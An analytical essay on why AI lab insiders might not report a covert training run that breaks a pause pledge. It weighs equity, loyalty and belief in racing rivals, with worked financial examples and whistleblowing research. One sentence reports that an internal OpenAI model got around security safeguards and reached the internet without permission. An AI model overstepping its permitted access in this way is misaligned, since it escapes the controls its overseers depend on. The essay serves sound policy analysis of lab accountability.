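# Why AI Lab Staff Might Stay Silent About a Broken Pause: Equity, Loyalty and Belief in Racing Rivals

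## What has to be true for an insider to report a covert run

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, sometimes make a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or scaling AI models, either outright or when stated conditions are met. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has kept this promise. A covert run is training that the commitment forbids and that the company hides from outsiders. The people best placed to reveal one are insiders, meaning employees, contractors and recent leavers who know facts about the training that outsiders do not. It is uncertain whether they would, because many of them own part of the company, feel loyal to it, or worry about what its rivals are doing.

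Calder is an invented AI lab. In March it announces that it will not train a successor to its current model until outside testers have approved its security. In April about fifty of its staff start training the successor anyway, on a cluster that Calder publicly says it uses to serve customers. The project has a dull name, everyone on it signs an extra confidentiality form, and the chief executive keeps telling journalists that the pause is in effect. Joan, an engineer on the project, could object to her manager or write to the board, and many people in her place would try that first. But an internal complaint leaves Calder in control of what happens next. An external report would go to a regulator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public.

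### The pauses developers promise now

As of December 2026, the clearest real example of a pause commitment is Anthropic's, and it is short. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by then. It has also halted general releases of new frontier models until its tools for catching misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve later ones.

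In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes these steps as voluntary and unilateral, and still regards a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but states no test for deciding this. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier safety policy was more definite. It committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2026.

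In its most recent pause, OpenAI held up training of its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). At the end of November, the company published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An insider cannot report a breach of this document because it is a proposal for the industry.

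None of this coverage alleges a covert run at either company. Calder is a stand-in for a case that nobody has documented.

### The four premises behind "someone would tell"

A natural reply to worries about covert runs is that too many people would know, and someone would tell. Spelled out, the reply needs four things to be true:

1. Some staff know about the run.
2. They recognise that it violates the commitment.
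3. At least one of them is willing to report it.
4. That person can reach someone who acts.

The safest premise is probably that some insiders would know about the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors that developers listed for several well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The three companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out other people who might notice something, such as data centre builders and suppliers' staff.

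A lab that meant to cheat could work with far fewer people. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator might confine the work to a small, vetted group kept under surveillance, and that automation could reduce the number of people needed. The point about automation looks more pressing than it did in 2025. Constantin notes that Anthropic now says it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Faster research makes a smaller team more practical, though it doesn't necessarily mean fewer witnesses. Some witnesses would remain in any case, including the company's leaders and whoever maintains the machines.

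Those people matter because outsiders have little other evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might police a ban on some kinds of AI research. It observes that data centres and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Its proposals therefore include secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers, strong incentives to use them, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

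Violations are hard to recognise, as Anthropic's delay shows. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) picks out a footnote in Amodei's essay: the company has not paused its smaller-scale internal research and development, which will let it make up some of the lost time. An engineer who noticed a sizeable training run in December would therefore have to know where smaller-scale work ends and pretraining of the next generation begins. The 14-day rule raises a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether an experiment aims at capability or safety, when many serve both. Anthropic also sets the end date. If pretraining began in January, an employee who thought the security work was unfinished would have a disagreement with management, and it is hard to see how she could call it a breach.

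None of that implies bad faith, since any workable promise has edges. But the edges give a reluctant witness somewhere to stand. Suppose Joan's manager tells her that the April run is a "scaling test" and that the lawyers have looked at it. She could ask how large the test is and what becomes of the model afterwards. She could also leave it there. Three things might incline her to leave it there:

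- her equity, meaning shares, or rights whose value follows the company's value, that she receives as pay
- her loyalty to Calder, its mission or the people she works with
- a racing belief, the belief that rivals are continuing, openly or secretly, and will gain a dangerous lead if her own company stops

Equity, loyalty and the belief that rivals are racing all affect whether an insider is willing to report a covert run. Earlier and less visibly, they also affect whether she concludes that there is anything to report.

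Equity, loyalty and belief in racing rivals have much less to do with whether a report reaches someone who acts. That depends on institutions, including whistleblower laws and outsiders with both the authority and a reason to look inside the lab. A journalist can publish Joan's account but can't inspect a cluster. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Evaluators like these could give staff someone on site to report to, but Calder has none.

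The four conditions do not all have to hold for the same person. Joan might know about the run and be unwilling to report it, but tell a braver friend on another team. If the friend reported it, her account would be second-hand, and a regulator or an editor could more easily dismiss it.

### One engineer, four reasons for silence

Suppose Joan knows about the run, is sure it breaks the promise, and has the number of an evaluator who would take her call, but still doesn't call. There are at least four possible explanations, and one way to tell them apart is to remove the obstacles one at a time and see whether she calls.

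She may fear that Calder will work out who talked, dismiss her and perhaps sue, and that other labs won't hire her afterwards. If so, a channel that reliably hid her name would be enough for her to report, and strong legal protection against retaliation might be too.

She might have such a channel and still not use it, perhaps because most of her savings are in Calder shares. News of a broken pause could push the price down whoever the source was, so anonymity wouldn't protect her from that loss. Changing what she owns, or compensating her for what she stands to lose, would help.

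It is hard to say how far a share price would fall on such news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced its delay. If investors were rewarding the pause, they might sell the shares on learning that it was a sham. But this was a single morning, after a weekend of rumours about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, and the price may have moved for other reasons.

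Suppose Joan is also compensated for any loss on her shares. She thinks the run is wrong and has told her manager so, but she still won't report it, out of loyalty to people she has worked beside for four years and a company she has defended to her family. Measures that would have worked on fear and money might make her less willing, because a reward for a secret tip can look like payment for a betrayal. She might report the run if colleagues joined her, or if Calder had invited the evaluator in and told staff to be frank.

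In the last version, Joan thinks the run is right. Calder's leaders have told the project team that a rival never stopped training, and she believes them. She feels no duty to report the run, because she thinks a report would hand a dangerous technology to someone worse. Protection, money and a friendlier channel would therefore not lead her to report. Good evidence that the rival had stopped might change her mind. So might a reciprocal pause that binds several developers, since she would then have less reason to think that Calder's restraint helped its competitors.

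The four Joans look identical from outside. Actual employees will often have several of these reasons at once, and may not know which one is keeping them silent. The distinction still matters in practice, because a law written for the frightened Joan could do everything it was meant to do and still not lead the convinced Joan to report.

### When the whole staff has the same reason

The argument that someone would tell relies largely on how many people know. Even if each person is unlikely to talk, with fifty people there are fifty chances that someone will. This reasoning is sound when people decide independently, but much weaker when the same cause influences everyone's decision.

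An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of reporting, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the fifty people on Calder's project, with a 5% probability each, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Now suppose everyone's willingness to report depends on a single belief, such as whether a rival is still training. Half the time the staff don't believe it, and each employee has a 10% chance of reporting. The other half of the time they do, and nobody reports. The average employee's chance of reporting is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls to about 50%, because it is about 99.5% when the staff doubt the story and zero when they accept it. A survey that measured only average willingness to report would give the same result here as it would if employees decided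 independently.

Adding people doesn't help in this version. With 287 people, the number on the GPT-4 list, a report would be practically certain if they decided independently, but the shared cause would keep the chance at 50%. This result depends heavily on the extreme assumption that nobody would report if the staff accepted the story. Suppose each person's chance of reporting is 9% if the staff doubt the story and 1% if they accept it, which again averages 5%. Fifty people now give about a 69% chance of a report, and 287 give about 97%. So a large staff remains a safeguard as long as the shared motive leaves each person some small chance of talking. Silence is most likely when the team is small and the motive is strong enough to silence nearly everyone on it.

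Some reasons for silence are more widely shared than others. Fear depends partly on private circumstances such as savings, a visa or a family, but it can also come from a contract term that everyone has signed. Everyone who holds shares in the company gains or loses with the same share price. Loyalty and the belief that rivals are racing can spread through a team that hears the same briefings and eats lunch together. Management also chooses who joins a covert project, and it probably wouldn't choose doubters. If it picks fifty people, their decisions about whether to report may therefore be far from independent.

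Baker and colleagues identify the same two factors, headcount and loyalty, in their study of how states might check one another's compliance with an AI agreement. Three of the six methods they examine rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". The weakness they name for interviews is that accomplices may be able to lie without detection. Loyalty presumably matters there too, since it gives an interviewee a reason to lie.

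Their suggestions for such programmes fit some of the Joans better than others. Letting employees confidentially see what their employer has told verifiers would help them recognise a violation, because they could compare the claim with what they know. Anonymous reporting addresses fear, and financial rewards address the financial motive for silence. Norms in favour of whistleblowing might loosen loyalty. None of these measures is aimed at an employee who thinks the violation is justified. The setting is also more favourable to reporting than Calder's, because verifiers could have regular in-person contact with staff under an agreement between states, whereas a company that pauses alone doesn't have to grant that access.

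Believing that AI is dangerous can lead staff either to report a covert run or to stay silent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects that whistleblowers may be effective because people inside a secret training run may be afraid of what they are building. That is plausible, and because the fear would be shared, it would raise everyone's chance of reporting at once. But an engineer who thinks the successor model could be catastrophic has a strong reason to expose the run only if she believes that exposure would stop such work everywhere. If she believes it would stop only Calder, she may decide that it is safest to keep quiet and keep working.

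## What lab staff own and what a report could cost them

AI labs pay their staff partly in equity, and at the largest labs that equity can be worth many times the salary. How much an employee would lose by reporting a covert run depends on the size of her holding and on how much of it she already owns outright or has sold.

### From grant to cash

Lab staff usually receive equity as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. Options become valuable when the share price rises above the exercise price. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*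 (2026). The company listed at $83 a share on 19 November 2026, so the average option was then worth about $80.

The employee's grant vests, meaning that it becomes hers in instalments, and she normally loses whatever hasn't vested when she leaves. A common American schedule runs for four years and has a one-year cliff, so nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a full year's worth vests at once. Someone who leaves in month eleven gets no shares. OpenAI dropped its cliff at the end of 2025, so a new engineer there has less reason to stay quiet until her first anniversary, although most of her grant still hasn't vested.

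Vested shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell because there is no open market for them. Labs have dealt with this through tender offers, in which they arrange for investors to buy staff shares. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites The Information's count of at least eight share sales at OpenAI in five years, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. One sale in October 2025 came to $6.6 billion. OpenAI began planning another in June 2026, while filing draft paperwork for a listing. Staff can't choose the date of a tender offer. If news of a covert run broke while the company was arranging one, the investors might withdraw, and colleagues who had waited a year to sell could resent the person who reported the run.

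A listing creates an open market for shares, but insiders usually can't sell straight away because they have signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible after the company reports its 2026 results. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) gives the share counts from the prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors. Non-founder directors, officers, consultants, and current and former employees could sell up to 315 million shares on day one. Four more batches, about 1.3 billion shares in all, become eligible for sale between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the annual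 results. Those later batches include business partners' shares. In early December, an employee who sold everything she could on the first day still has about nine tenths of her stock.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this figure and adds that the company's stock-based pay equalled 46.2% of its revenue. Google's average before it went public was about a sixth as large, adjusted for inflation. The $1.5 million is one year's pay, so an employee who joined several years ago and kept her shares could hold far more. Senior researchers' pay probably raises the average.

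The most quoted figure for Anthropic staff's stock awards is $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of about 5,300 staff. According to EconoTimes, it comes from the final prospectus, which lists about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units. At $83 each, these come to $232.5 billion, before tax and before the roughly $5 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise the options. None of the restricted stock units, which account for about $85 billion, had met their service condition on the day of the listing. At least 37% of the total was therefore unvested, and more if some of the options were unvested too.

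The total may also include some of the founders' wealth. The aggregate counts don't separate the founders' awards from everyone else's, and Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that the seven founders, all billionaires, hold options as well. Dividing the pool by headcount could therefore credit ordinary staff with the founders' options. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives a much larger total, putting the staff's overnight gain at $430 billion. The first day's rise in the share price can't explain the gap, since Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values the options and other awards at a little over $270 billion at that day's close. The larger figure presumably includes other holdings, such as the founders' stakes or shares that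 staff already owned outright.

Bands are more informative than either total. *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (Cameron and IANS, 2026) reports the bands below, which are Hill.com estimates. They come from a model, so they deserve some caution.

| Estimated holding | Employees | Share of about 5,300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 million | about 5,100 | 96% |
| Above $10 million | up to 2,800 | 53% |
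| Above $100 million | about 600 | 11% |

CNBC's count for the top band is lower, at least 400. If the middle band is roughly right, the median employee holds something like $10 million, less than a quarter of the $44 million mean. That is still a great deal of money to put at risk.

She probably also joined recently. IANS notes that Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the staff it had in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. On an ordinary four-year schedule, none of them would have vested half of their first grant. Anthropic's schedules may differ, but a typical employee there probably holds equity that is worth a lot on paper and mostly can't be sold for now. Much of it probably also still depends on her staying.

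### Losing value, losing the grant, losing what was already earned

Even if Joan, the engineer on Calder's covert run, stayed anonymous, a report could cost her money by lowering the share price. Investors would learn that Calder's leaders had lied, regulators and lawyers might get involved, and the successor model might never be released.

The lock-up could prevent Joan from selling her shares before she reports, and so could insider trading law. In the United States, insiders may not trade on important information that investors lack, and a secret training run at a listed company that claims to be pausing would probably count as such information. If Joan sold in May and reported in June, the authorities might investigate her as well as Calder.

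If Calder dismissed her, she would lose the unvested part of her grant. Calder would first have to identify her, or at least suspect her, so anonymity offers real protection. She would lose the same shares by resigning to speak freely, which makes resignation more expensive than an anonymous tip.

Vested shares ought to be safe if an employee is dismissed or resigns, but whether they are depends on what the employee has signed. In May 2024 it emerged that many OpenAI staff had signed, or felt they had to sign, agreements with alarming terms.

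### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to accept broad nondisclosure clauses and non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticising the company. The ban on criticism had no end date and covered criticism based entirely on public facts. By Piper's account, a former employee could have breached it by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public paper was poor, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements are routine in the technology industry, but threatening vested equity was unusual. At least one departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected to forfeit a large sum by refusing.

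OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and said the company was changing the language. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the clause bound both sides.

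OpenAI had never used the power, but an employee deciding whether to sign could not know that it never would. The threat could also have worked without being used, because if everyone obeyed it, OpenAI would have had nothing to enforce.

The remedy was one company's promise. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it didn't change the law that had allowed OpenAI to propose such terms, so any other frontier lab could do the same. They think a court might well refuse to enforce such a clause against a genuine whistleblower. The prospect of a lawsuit could still deter people, even if the company would eventually lose. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress when they wrote, would have stopped companies from using contracts to waive the rights it created.

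Terms like these matter most for people who left recently. Someone who left Calder last month has no job or unvested shares there to lose, and she may still know exactly what the cluster is doing. Reporting would cost her less money than it would cost any other witness, unless a contract makes her vested shares depend on her silence.

### What reporting would cost Joan

Some invented numbers show how the price fall and the forfeiture combine. Suppose Joan's equity is worth $10 million, close to the estimated median at Anthropic, with $6 million vested and $4 million unvested. The covert run has a 5% chance of coming to light if she stays silent and an 80% chance if she reports it. If it comes to light, the share price falls by 30%. Reporting also brings a 50% chance of losing her job, which for simplicity doesn't depend on whether the run comes to light.

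If she says nothing, her expected holding is $10 million × (1 − 0.05 × 0.3), or $9.85 million. If she reports, the expected share price is 76% of today's (1 − 0.8 × 0.3). Her vested shares are then worth $4.56 million on average. Her unvested shares would be worth $3.04 million, but she has only an even chance of keeping them, so their expected value is $1.52 million. Her expected holding is therefore $6.08 million, about $3.8 million less than if she says nothing. Roughly $2.25 million of that loss comes from the lower price and $1.5 million from forfeited shares.

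Joan's expected loss varies considerably with the mix of vested and unvested equity and the size of the price fall. The table shows it in millions of dollars, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Joan's equity | Price falls 10% | Price falls 30% | Price falls 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2M vested, $8M unvested | 4.43 | 5.29 | 6.58 |
| $6M vested, $4M unvested | 2.59 | 3.77 | 5.54 |
| $10M vested, none unvested | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.50 |

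With a small price fall, the size of the loss depends almost entirely on vesting, and the newcomer in the top row loses about six times as much as the veteran in the bottom row. With a large fall the gap narrows, because everyone's shares lose value and the shares the newcomer forfeits are worth less anyway. In the middle case, perfect job security would save Joan about $1.5 million, but she would still lose the other $2.25 million.

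Nobody knows how far a lab's shares would fall on proof that it had faked its pause. A 30% fall would be severe, but staff at a newly listed company may see swings nearly that large for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's shares touched $115.10 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on the second, a drop of 23%, during a general sell-off in technology stocks.

Joan's expected loss from speaking also depends on what she thinks her colleagues will do. If she sees a 50% chance that the run will become public without her, her expected loss shrinks to about $2.4 million, because the price may fall anyway. People who expect to be the only witness therefore have the most to lose from speaking.

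A contract like OpenAI's old one raises the expected cost of reporting for former staff. Suppose a former Calder engineer holds $10 million in vested shares. Reporting costs her $2.25 million through the fall in the share price. If she also sees a 20% chance that Calder would cancel her shares for talking, her expected loss rises to $3.8 million, the same as Joan's. The clause removes the financial advantage of having left, even though Calder would probably never use it.

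The example leaves out lost salary, legal bills and the chance that other labs won't hire her, which would all raise the cost of reporting. It also leaves out any whistleblower's reward, which would lower that cost. Finally, it treats losing a dollar as equally painful for everyone, which is hard to defend when these people's circumstances differ so much.

### Staff can profit from the covert run

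The comparison so far, between a run that stays secret and one that comes to light, leaves out the case where Calder kept its promise. Joan's shares would be worth something in that case too, but quite possibly less than they are worth with the run going on.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth. It also discloses that the company delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its protection against model theft. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in these documents, so a warning alone proves little. The business plan is better evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core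 of the plan as AI that speeds up the company's own AI research, and reads Anthropic as claiming that it will lose to rivals without it. If investors value the company on that basis, a long pause by one lab threatens what they are paying for.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning after news of its latest delay, which seems to point the other way, but the rise is hard to interpret. Anthropic announced the delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November, eleven days after the listing (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, so investors knew at least some of this beforehand. The response to a delay of several weeks is also weak evidence of how investors would treat an open-ended stop.

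Suppose an honest pause would leave Calder's shares 10% below the price they would reach with a successful covert run. On the same scale as before, Joan's equity is worth $9 million if Calder really pauses. With the covert run under way and a 5% chance of exposure, it is worth $9.85 million, so the broken promise has made her about $850,000 richer in expectation. She gains as long as the chance of exposure stays below one in three. At that chance, the expected loss from a 30% fall equals the 10% loss from pausing. Since the chance of exposure depends on how many of her colleagues talk, each person's silence supports the value of everyone else's shares.

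While the run is secret, investors believe in the pause and price the shares accordingly. They would raise the price later, when Calder released the successor or its research visibly sped up. Whoever still held shares then would gain, and vesting and lock-ups ensure that most staff still hold theirs. If investors liked the pause, they would pay a premium for the shares in the meantime.

Equity can also give staff a reason to speak up. An owner who expects the truth to come out eventually has a financial reason to want the run stopped early, before the lie and the penalties grow. She would much prefer an internal complaint to an external report, because if the run ends quietly, investors never hear about it. But if management ignores the complaint, her shares give her little leverage. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held jointly by the founders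 through a company, that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Other employees receive a class of stock with voting rights only on limited matters and no economic rights. Most of what staff own exposes them to the consequences of a covert run without giving them a say in whether it happens.

### Whether rich employees are freer to speak

There is a plausible argument that this wealth makes silence less likely. A person with $10 million in the bank doesn't need her job, can pay a good lawyer, and can live comfortably if other labs refuse to hire her. On this view, an engineer with a mortgage and a visa is more likely to stay silent, and a company that has made its staff rich has lost much of its hold over them.

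For cash, the argument is largely right. Suppose Joan had sold her $6 million of vested shares in a tender offer and kept only the unvested $4 million. Her expected loss from reporting would fall from $3.8 million to $2.4 million. Her worst outcome would also be quite comfortable. If she were fired and the price collapsed, she would still have $6 million, less tax, instead of $4.2 million in shares that she might not be able to sell. It seems plausible that this guaranteed minimum would do more to give someone the courage to report than the lower expected loss would.

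Wealth in shares works differently, because the expected loss grows with the holding. If Joan had five times as much equity, $30 million vested and $20 million unvested, her expected loss would also be five times as large, at about $19 million. The loss is 38% of her holding in either case. She could absorb the larger loss more easily, but it is far from obvious that people find it easier to give up $19 million than $3.8 million. Headlines about Anthropic's new millionaires mostly describe wealth in shares. As of early December, staff there have been able to sell at most a tenth of their stock since the listing, though some will have sold more in the two earlier sales that Wilson describes, in May 2025 and early 2026.

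OpenAI's repeated tender offers make it the better place to look for the effect, since its staff have had more chances to take cash out. Some staff evidently didn't need cash on the scale of the October 2025 sale to speak out. Bullock and Arnold recount that in 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about serious AI risks. It is unknown whether the later sales led more staff to speak out, and counting public critics before and after wouldn't be enough to tell, because so much else changed in the same period.

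Cashing out also affects who is still at the lab to notice a violation. Some people who no longer need the salary will leave, and within a few months they will know little about current training. Those who stay have chosen the work over retirement, which suggests that they like it, believe in it, or are fond of their colleagues. They may have little fear of being fired and still not want to report. Labs can also restore the financial tie with new grants, so that a veteran who has already cashed out again has several million dollars waiting to vest.

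The argument is therefore strongest for someone who left a lab recently, has sold most of her shares and has signed nothing that restricts her. She has little left to lose by reporting and still knows something worth reporting.

Even an employee who doesn't want the money for herself may care about the share price. Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Fore estimates could come to more than $100 billion. An engineer who had made a similar promise might see a 30% fall in the share price as money taken from the charities she meant to fund, and feel she had no right to cause it.

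## What studies of stock pay and whistleblowing found

Joan stands to lose $3.8 million by reporting, which gives her a reason to stay silent, but people don't always do what pays best. The closest research on whether stock keeps staff quiet concerns accounting fraud. Staff at a company that falsifies its accounts are in a position rather like Joan's, since they hold stock whose price depends partly on a secret.

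### Option grants at companies that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies give ordinary staff more stock options while misreporting their finances. They started with class-action lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2011. According to a press release from Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal was a professor, the sample had 784 cases, involving 663 firms and 1,243 years of alleged violations. They compared these firms with all the firms in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

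The researchers measured the stock options granted to rank-and-file staff, those below senior management, as a percentage of all the company's shares. They chose options because misreporting usually keeps the share price high, so option holders gain while the misreporting continues. ProMarket, an economics magazine, reports the averages that Call presented at a conference in Toronto.

| Firms | Options granted to rank and file, % of shares |
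|---|---|
| No alleged violation | 1.62 |
| Misreporting firms, before the violation | 2.17 |
| Misreporting firms, during it | 2.49 |
| Misreporting firms, after it | 1.67 |
| Misreporting firms with a whistleblower | 1.37 |
| Misreporting firms without one | 2.44 |

Misreporting firms that had no whistleblower therefore granted 78% more options than those that had one. Grants fell by about a third after the violations ended (the published figure is 32%). Accounts of the study also say that grants were 14% higher during violations. *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) describes this as a comparison with firms that nobody had accused, but that gap is about 54% based on the averages. The 14% roughly matches the increase over the same firms' earlier grants, from 2.17% to 2.49%.

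Misreporting firms already granted more options than the control group before they misreported. The gap was 0.55 percentage points then and 0.87 during the violations, so only the 0.32-point increase looks like a response to the misconduct.

The 78% gap rests on a small number of firms with whistleblowers. Morris reports that only about 10% of the 663 companies had one, which would be about 66. Posner (2016), in a summary for a law firm's blog, adds that the gap also appears in the options staff already held, which were 3.47% of shares at firms with a whistleblower and 6.14% at firms without one. The sample includes only firms that had been caught, or at least sued. If options are very good at buying silence, the firms where they worked best may be missing from it, and the study would understate the effect.

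### Sloan's objection and other explanations

In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan (2016) calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. As Posner notes, Call and colleagues had used the word "circumstantial" themselves, because they couldn't observe why any employee did or didn't speak. In Columbia's press release, Rajgopal made the causal claim that even a small increase in stock incentives can reduce the chance of a report, but the study found only an association.

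The extra options also look surprisingly small for a bribe. At a hypothetical company worth $5 billion with 10,000 employees, raising grants from 2.17% to 2.49% of its shares would add options on $16 million of stock, or $1,600 per employee, and an option on a share is worth less than the share itself. A manager who wanted to silence six accountants who knew about a fraud would do better to pay only those six. The averages can't show whether the extra options went to employees who knew about fraud.

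Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested two other explanations that Sloan raised. A company short of cash may pay staff in options to save on salaries, and may also be more tempted to manipulate its earnings. Or a company may inflate its share price first and then pay in options because overvalued stock is a cheap way to pay people. They found that neither explained their results in a sample of 9,508 firm-years, each covering one firm for one year. But they studied earnings management, meaning choices that make reported results misleading, and did not measure whistleblowing.

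The main finding in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) is that firms whose staff held more options did more to flatter their earnings, for example by overproducing inventory or giving customers unusually easy credit. This raises the possibility of reverse causation, in which generous grants lead to misconduct by encouraging staff to help inflate results. Management need not have intended the grants as hush money. The association was stronger in firms with fewer employees and weaker in firms with more independent boards. The research also suggests that monitors pay closer attention to financial reporting when staff receive large grants, which may partly offset the effect.

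Growth could produce the same pattern. A company that is hiring fast hands out many options, and it comes under pressure to keep reporting growth when business slows. Optimism could also produce it, because staff who expect the shares to soar are happy to take options and may be slow to suspect fraud. Company culture is another possible explanation. Columbia's release mentions that firms with arrogant cultures were more likely both to misreport and to use stock pay, but it doesn't treat this as a problem for the finding.

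Grants may have fallen after the violations because of an accounting change. In the mid-2000s, American companies had to start counting options as an expense, and many granted fewer. A comparison with control firms in the same year would account for this, but a simple before-and-after average doesn't. Company size might also explain part of the 78% gap. Very large companies have more potential witnesses, and their grants tend to be a smaller percentage of their shares, so whistleblowing could be more common where the percentage is low even if options had no effect on whether employees spoke up.

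It is still quite possible that options buy some silence. But the 78% is a poor guide to how much.

### What option holders say they would do

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides which kind of stock each participant faces. In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper under revision, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson gave a story to 211 people who had received stock options from an employer. In the story, a department manager who gets about 80% of yearly pay in options discovers that the division manager is recording expenses as assets, which inflates the company's earnings. Participants rated how likely they would be to report this through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

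The story came in four versions. A quarter of the options vested either the next day or in four years. The shares traded at $30, and the exercise price was either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which didn't.

Participants whose valuable options vested the next day were the most willing to report, with an average of 6.04, even though they had the most to lose the next day. This is the opposite of what Joan's arithmetic predicts. Participants whose options had out-of-reach prices and four years left to vest came next, at 5.80. The other two groups averaged about 5.4, if the four groups were of similar size. The gap of about 0.6 points between the first group and these last two is modest, roughly a third of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers varied.

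Scheetz and colleagues suggest that a concrete and immediate stake makes people act quickly to limit the damage to the company. They also considered another explanation, that people meant to sell first. Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and 85% said they realised that this was insider trading. However, people who intended to sell were no more likely to intend to report, so the answers don't show that a chance to cash out encouraged reporting.

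The researchers also compared the option holders with 216 salaried employees. The employees averaged 5.85 and the option holders 5.69. The difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers took as support for Sloan. However, 57% of the salaried employees had held stock options at some point, which weakens the comparison.

A more basic reason for caution is that people risk nothing by saying they would report, and most said they would, with an average answer close to 6 out of 7. The results also cover only the anonymous hotline. Scheetz and colleagues asked about reporting to an external source, which is the kind of report that would expose a covert run, but left those answers out of the analysis.

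*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that managers could sell freely. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report when large rewards were on offer. Without large rewards, it could make a whistleblowing system less effective. A plausible reason is that managers who can't sell must bear any fall in the price, which a reward can offset. Most lab staff resemble the managers with restricted stock, because vesting rules and lock-ups stop them from selling much. Unless somebody pays well for evidence of a broken pause, these restrictions could discourage them from reporting it.

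In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, a laboratory experiment on wrongdoing that benefits a firm at the public's expense, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found that financial rewards significantly increased reporting and did little to displace people's concern for how others would judge them. So the prospect of losing money can probably deter people from reporting, though the sums in laboratory experiments are usually small.

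### Thirty people who spoke

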